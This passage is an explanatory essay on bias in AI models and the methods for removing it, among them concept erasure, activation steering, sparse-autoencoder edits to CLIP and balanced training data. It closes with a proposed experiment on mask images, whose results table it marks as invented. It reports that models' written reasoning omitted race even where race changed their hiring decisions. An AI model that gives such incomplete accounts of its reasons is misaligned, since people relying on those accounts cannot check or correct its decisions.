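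Another eraser, which other researchers had proposed for medical images, made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. It calculates the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts that difference from each embedding. This raised the AUC for detecting a tube among those patients by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the untouched embeddings.

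### Limits on every method

Part of this trade-off applies to nonlinear erasers too. If predictions of who is an engineer are independent of gender, the program must label the same share of men and women as engineers. Suppose it labels 50 men and 50 women as engineers. At best, it misses 20 of the 70 male engineers and wrongly labels 20 women as engineers along with the 30 who are, so it is wrong about 40 of the 200 people. No other equal share does better, and therefore no method or architecture can exceed 80 per cent accuracy under this constraint.

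The same predictions treat people with the same job differently, because the program recognises all the female engineers but only 50 of the 70 male ones. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are correlated, an embedding that is completely independent of the attribute can't be used to make informative predictions that treat people with the same task label alike. This is another form of the conflict between fairness criteria in the COMPAS case. It also means that some of the performance loss Akbari and colleagues measured must come from the correlation between gender and profession in their data, however good the model is.

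*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information any perfect eraser can keep. Let X be the original embedding, X′ the erased one and A the attribute. Then

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A).

The left side is the information that X′ contains about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains when A is known. If there are eight equally likely embeddings, four for women and four for men, identifying one takes three bits. Knowing the gender leaves four possibilities, or two bits, so a perfect eraser can keep at most two of the three bits. It can reach that limit by pairing each woman's embedding with a man's and giving both the same new embedding.

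In this example, perfect erasure loses only one bit of information. The proof assumes that the number of possible embeddings is finite and that no embedding occurs in both groups. If some embeddings are more common than others and the two groups' frequencies don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information.

Keeping the maximum amount of information doesn't guarantee a useful result. In the example, the eraser could pair a stern woman with a smiling man and still reach the limit. *MUtE* (2026) also points out that matching the overall distributions allows arbitrary distortions of the space, which could ruin an image search that relies on nearby images being alike.

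A related theorem covers removing concepts from image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that if two concepts are entangled, no method can completely remove one and leave the other unchanged. Results from thirteen existing methods were consistent with the predicted trade-off.

These theorems limit what any embedding can do, whatever the network's architecture, so they would apply equally to a network redesigned to avoid the bias.

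### Someone has to name the attribute

LEACE could in principle correct the bias that Boisnard sees in SigLIP. An engineer would label images of African and European masks by origin, then use LEACE to erase linear information about origin from their embeddings. Boisnard's political score is linear in the image embedding, so the two groups would then have the same average score on those images. The averages would be only approximately equal if the program scaled the embeddings back to length 1. The model's architecture and earlier layers would not have to change.

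But fifteen masks would be far too few. In the X-ray study, one of the averages depended on about 100 images with a tube, and He and colleagues warn that with so few images the guarantee holds only approximately for new patients. Erasing the difference would also make it harder to search for African masks. The engineer could instead project out the political axis, but then every artwork would get the same political score.

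All these methods need someone to specify the attribute. Projection needs word pairs, and LEACE needs a label for each example used to fit it. The version of their method that Akbari and colleagues call "unsupervised" needs no task labels, but it still needs labels for gender or race. Hai and Li note that linear erasers also assume that the bias lies in a linear subspace.

*Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) relaxes the requirement a little. It uses a psychological theory that people judge social groups mainly by warmth and competence, so the engineer doesn't have to define a separate direction for each group. But someone still has to choose those two qualities, and they wouldn't cover a link between masks and politics. Before Boisnard compared the models, nobody had a reason to collect the labelled images needed to erase that link.

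## Do steering and retraining reduce biased behaviour?

Steering and retraining can both reduce biased behaviour, sometimes by more than half, without a new architecture. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, and retraining changes its weights. The clearest successes involve race and gender, which researchers could name and label beforehand. Some fixes stop working when the prompt changes, and others damage the model's abilities or leave associations that indirect tests can still detect. Nobody seems to have tried to correct a pattern like the one Boisnard found in SigLIP's scores for African masks.

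### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Telling a language model not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants whose applications differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about two percentage points in four open models.

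The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

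The gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The 10 per cent test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for 63 résumés where changing the applicant's group changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

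Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the activations of the four open models. For each layer, they averaged the activations for each of two groups and used the difference to find a direction u of length 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the groups average 4 and 2 along u, then b is 3. Every applicant moves to 3, including one who starts at 4.5. Ordinary projection would move everyone to 0, far from where either group normally lies. When the researchers tried ordinary projection on Gemma-3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers.

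With the edit at every layer, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from short, artificial scenarios, so the real résumés tested the edit on new cases. In another test, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit reduced this gap too, although the researchers had built the edit from more direct signs of race.

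The cost in general knowledge, measured with a test called MMLU, varied between models:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts usually left out detailed job descriptions. An employer also can't make this edit to a commercial model without access to its activations.

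### When the prompt format changes

An earlier edit was more fragile. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small models on invented university and job applications. Gemma 2B admitted 62 per cent of university applicants with white names and about 50 per cent of those with Black names. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite bias, so a correction that simply favoured one group could make some models more biased.

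Nguyen and Tan gave each set of qualifications four names, one suggesting each of four races, and recorded acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score for university admissions from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it to ignore affirmative action lowered the score to a perfect 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone, so the score means little without the acceptance rate.

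To find where Gemma represents race, the researchers looked for a part of its activations that, when swapped between two applicants, had the same effect as swapping their names. They then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average over all races. The score fell to 5.8 for university admissions, and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring. Acceptance rates rose by 5.0 points for admissions and 2.3 points for hiring.

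Editing the part found with university applications also worked for hiring, where it reduced the score from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the researchers presented the university applications as bulleted lists, the edit cut the acceptance rate from about 41 per cent to under 4 per cent.

Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from artificial data partly to see whether their edit had the same weakness. Their success may be due to larger models, editing every layer instead of one, or a simpler way of finding the direction. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

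### Switching off social features in CLIP

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, edited CLIP with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an embedding from a small number of features. They trained it without labels for gender, age or race, then used such labels to find features that were active for nearly everyone in one group but not in the others. They set the strongest of these to zero and rebuilt the embedding. The final embedding is a mixture,

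v′ = α × rebuilt embedding + (1 − α) × original embedding,

so α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The bias scores come from searching a collection of faces with neutral descriptions and measuring how far the results depart from an even gender split. Under the usual formula, a score of 18.8 means roughly 60 per cent of the results show one gender. The accuracy scores come from ImageNette, a simple test with ten kinds of object.

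| α | Accuracy, image encoder edited | Gender skew, image encoder edited | Accuracy, text encoder edited | Gender skew, text encoder edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 18.8 | 99.1% | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 16.2 | 99.1% | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 14.2 | 98.5% | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 11.7 | 96.3% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 10.6 | 87.8% | 13.2 |

Editing the image encoder at full strength made CLIP wrong on about four pictures in ten. Editing the text encoder at full strength also brought back much of the gender skew. The two scores at α = 0 differ, although they should be the same because neither version has changed the model, so differences of a couple of points in this table may not mean much.

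In a control experiment, the researchers switched off random features in the image encoder at α = 0.6. Gender skew was 14.1, compared with 13.9 when they switched off the gender features, so almost all of the improvement came from rebuilding the embedding, not from targeting gender features. The choice of features mattered more for race and age. At full strength, racial skew was 43.5 with the race features off and 57.6 with random features off.

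The method also reduced bias in models that answer questions about pictures. In InternVL2, the share of questions that got significantly different answers for men and women fell by 40 to 50 per cent, while general performance dropped by 4 to 10 points. On a separate set of images, where the right answer was that the picture doesn't give enough information, accuracy rose from 83.8 to 86.7 per cent for gender and from 43.1 to 47.5 per cent for age.

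### Side effects on other biases

Steering one feature can change answers on other subjects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this. Researchers turned 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down on a scale from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its general knowledge between −5 and 5, but its scores dropped sharply beyond that range.

Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent, though the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a feature about immigration itself. A feature's label may therefore not reliably indicate the effects of turning it up.

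Steering a feature for presenting multiple perspectives had the welcome side effect of reducing age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. But in limited experiments, carefully worded prompts were about as precise as steering.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) later compared five steering methods on three small open models. The methods improved bias scores by less than 20 per cent, perhaps because the models already did well on the tests. Whatever the researchers steered, the largest side effects were on social behaviour, such as flattery, and on moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent.

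A bias score can also improve without showing what has changed. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed answers unrelated to the stereotype.

### Balancing CLIP's training data

Retraining a model on different data removes the need to edit it while it runs. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to test how well this works. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general lean towards one group, such as preferring "man" to "woman" for pictures that show neither. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation.

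Suppose a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, including 80 male and 20 female engineers. The groups are the same size, so there is no representation bias, but 16 per cent of the men are engineers and only 4 per cent of the women. Removing 60 male engineers and 60 women with other jobs leaves 440 people in each group, 20 of them engineers, so both biases are zero. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' program does this for many occupations at once and is designed to remove as little data as possible. It discarded about 10 per cent of the data.

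In their main experiments, the researchers trained each model on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI. They switched some models from original to balanced data, or the reverse, partway through. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only for the final 10 per cent of training, so a short period of fine-tuning could correct it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

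CLIP might also connect pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machinery and other captions link machinery with men. The researchers therefore balanced words such as "computer" and "briefcase" as well. This left less representation bias but more association bias than balancing occupations alone, probably because the program couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

They also trained two SigLIP models with the same architecture, one on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. They gave each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and tested which one it picked as, for example, a nurse. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman.

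| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69 per cent of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65 per cent of the time. Balancing did not make these models less accurate. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 per cent, and the rate at which they found the right caption among the top five rose from 86.0 to 87.1 per cent. In the CLIP models, balancing improved classification but made retrieval worse, because it removed many pictures of people.

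The two kinds of bias resemble two of Boisnard's results. A constant that raises every work's political score is a general lean, and the African masks' high rank in SigLIP is an association. If the comparison holds, a short round of fine-tuning might change how many works SigLIP classifies as political but leave the masks near the top of the political ranking.

### Does fine-tuning remove a bias or hide it?

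A language model fine-tuned to avoid offensive answers can pass direct tests while keeping the association. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, showed this with a test adapted from psychology. The prompt lists words such as "management" and "wedding", and the model has to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is

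share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1.

If a model assigns Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. An even split gives 0. Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15. Jessica (2024) adds in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post on an early version of Bai and colleagues' study, that these associations predicted the models' choices in related decisions.

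*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) also found that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

Alignment training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, can make the hidden association more frequent. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. When they asked the model whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons or negative traits, agreement fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But when the model had to pair the words itself, the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an even split.

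These percentages measure how often the model favoured the stereotype, not how strongly. Sun and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer, so a 51 to 49 preference for the stereotype counted the same as a 99 to 1 preference.

The increase also depended on ambiguous words. The researchers found that a smaller aligned version of Llama 3 represented "black" and "white" in these prompts mainly as colours. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned 70B model's rate was 38.5 per cent. Alignment training seems to have worked when the model represented the question as being about race.

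Sun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. They got the best results by changing only the first 20 of its 32 layers:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped word pairings | 97.3% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with stated stereotypes | 61.1% | 11.5% |
| Biased answers on BBQ, a separate question set | 46.5% | 26.4% |
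| Responses without a clear answer | 0.7% | 3.7% |

Changing only the last 12 layers was less effective and left 17.4 per cent of responses without a clear answer.

This remedy made the model recognise race more readily, whereas Karvonen and Marks made race harder for the model to use. Both reduced bias, but in different tasks. Erasing race from a model's activations could disable any safeguards that depend on recognising it, so a company that makes an edit like Karvonen and Marks's should repeat the word-pairing test afterwards.

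Apsel and Jones found that a hidden association can also come and go while the weights stay the same. They gave the word-pairing test to four families of models, with and without written reasoning:

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

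The GPT figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude comparison used the same model in both conditions, which suggests that reasoning suppressed the association without removing it. Reasoning did not suppress non-social associations, such as the negative tone that "cause" acquires from phrases like "cause damage". Reasoning may therefore help only with stereotypes that a company has trained the model to avoid, and a link between masks and politics is probably not one of them.

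Newer versions of a model don't always show less hidden bias. In the story-writing test by Hirota and colleagues, the gender score fell from 26.3 for GPT-4o to 14.5 for GPT-5, but it rose from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Which biases have required a new architecture?

Researchers have reduced racial gaps in hiring decisions, gender skew in image searches, links between gender and occupation, and stereotyped word pairings without redesigning the networks. These results refute Boisnard's claim if it covers every bias inside a model's representations.

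An and colleagues insert an autoencoder into CLIP, and Karvonen and Marks add a calculation after each layer. Both methods leave the original network and its weights unchanged. He could reply that these additions still change the architecture, but if they count as transforming it, the claim no longer implies that correction is difficult. Data balancing and ordinary fine-tuning don't require any addition.

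The only biases shown to require a new design are limits on what a model can output. For example, a language model with too few dimensions can't produce some word rankings. Position bias also comes from a model's design, but averaging over shuffled inputs can reduce it. Searches for new architectures have produced fairer face recognition, but they haven't shown that other remedies would fail.

Like concept erasure, these corrections needed a known target, so they don't address biases that nobody has named. Even the general-purpose features in Claude were chosen by people looking for social bias. Some biases may also form too late to be corrected before release. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, argue that models can develop new biases as they try out different choices.

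Boisnard's political and colonial categories now have names, so researchers could try to correct them. Until someone does, his claim about these categories is untested.

### An experiment on the African masks

A test would start by training four models on the same image-text pairs, in the same order and with the same embedding size. Each model would combine either CLIP's softmax loss or SigLIP's sigmoid loss with either a ResNet or a Vision Transformer image encoder, so that all four combinations are covered. Researchers would train each version from three random starts, for twelve models in total, to see how much the results vary by chance. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over ten times as many, so a large company could afford this test.

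The researchers would then run the association test on African and European carnival masks, with several wordings and backgrounds, and compare the effect size d across models. They would need about 63 masks of each kind, not fifteen, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

These results are invented:

| | ResNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 0.1 | 0.2 |
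| Sigmoid loss | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Changing the loss raises d by 0.8 on average, and changing the encoder raises it by 0.1, so the loss would be the main cause of the difference between these models. If d were close to 1 in all four models, the data would be the most likely source, though the source could also be something all four designs share.

Next, the researchers would try to correct the model with the largest gap without changing its architecture or loss. They could edit its embeddings, or they could fine-tune it or retrain it from scratch on balanced captions, in which words about politics and colonialism accompany African and European masks equally often. They would have to decide in advance how small the gap must become and how much accuracy they are willing to lose. They would test the corrected model on masks from other museums and on new wordings, and check that a search for "African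 mask" still works.

If any of these corrections succeeded, Boisnard's claim that correction requires a new architecture would be false for the kind of bias he described. If they all failed, the researchers would still have to show that a redesigned network trained on the same data could close the gap. If that network also failed, the architecture would probably not be the obstacle.
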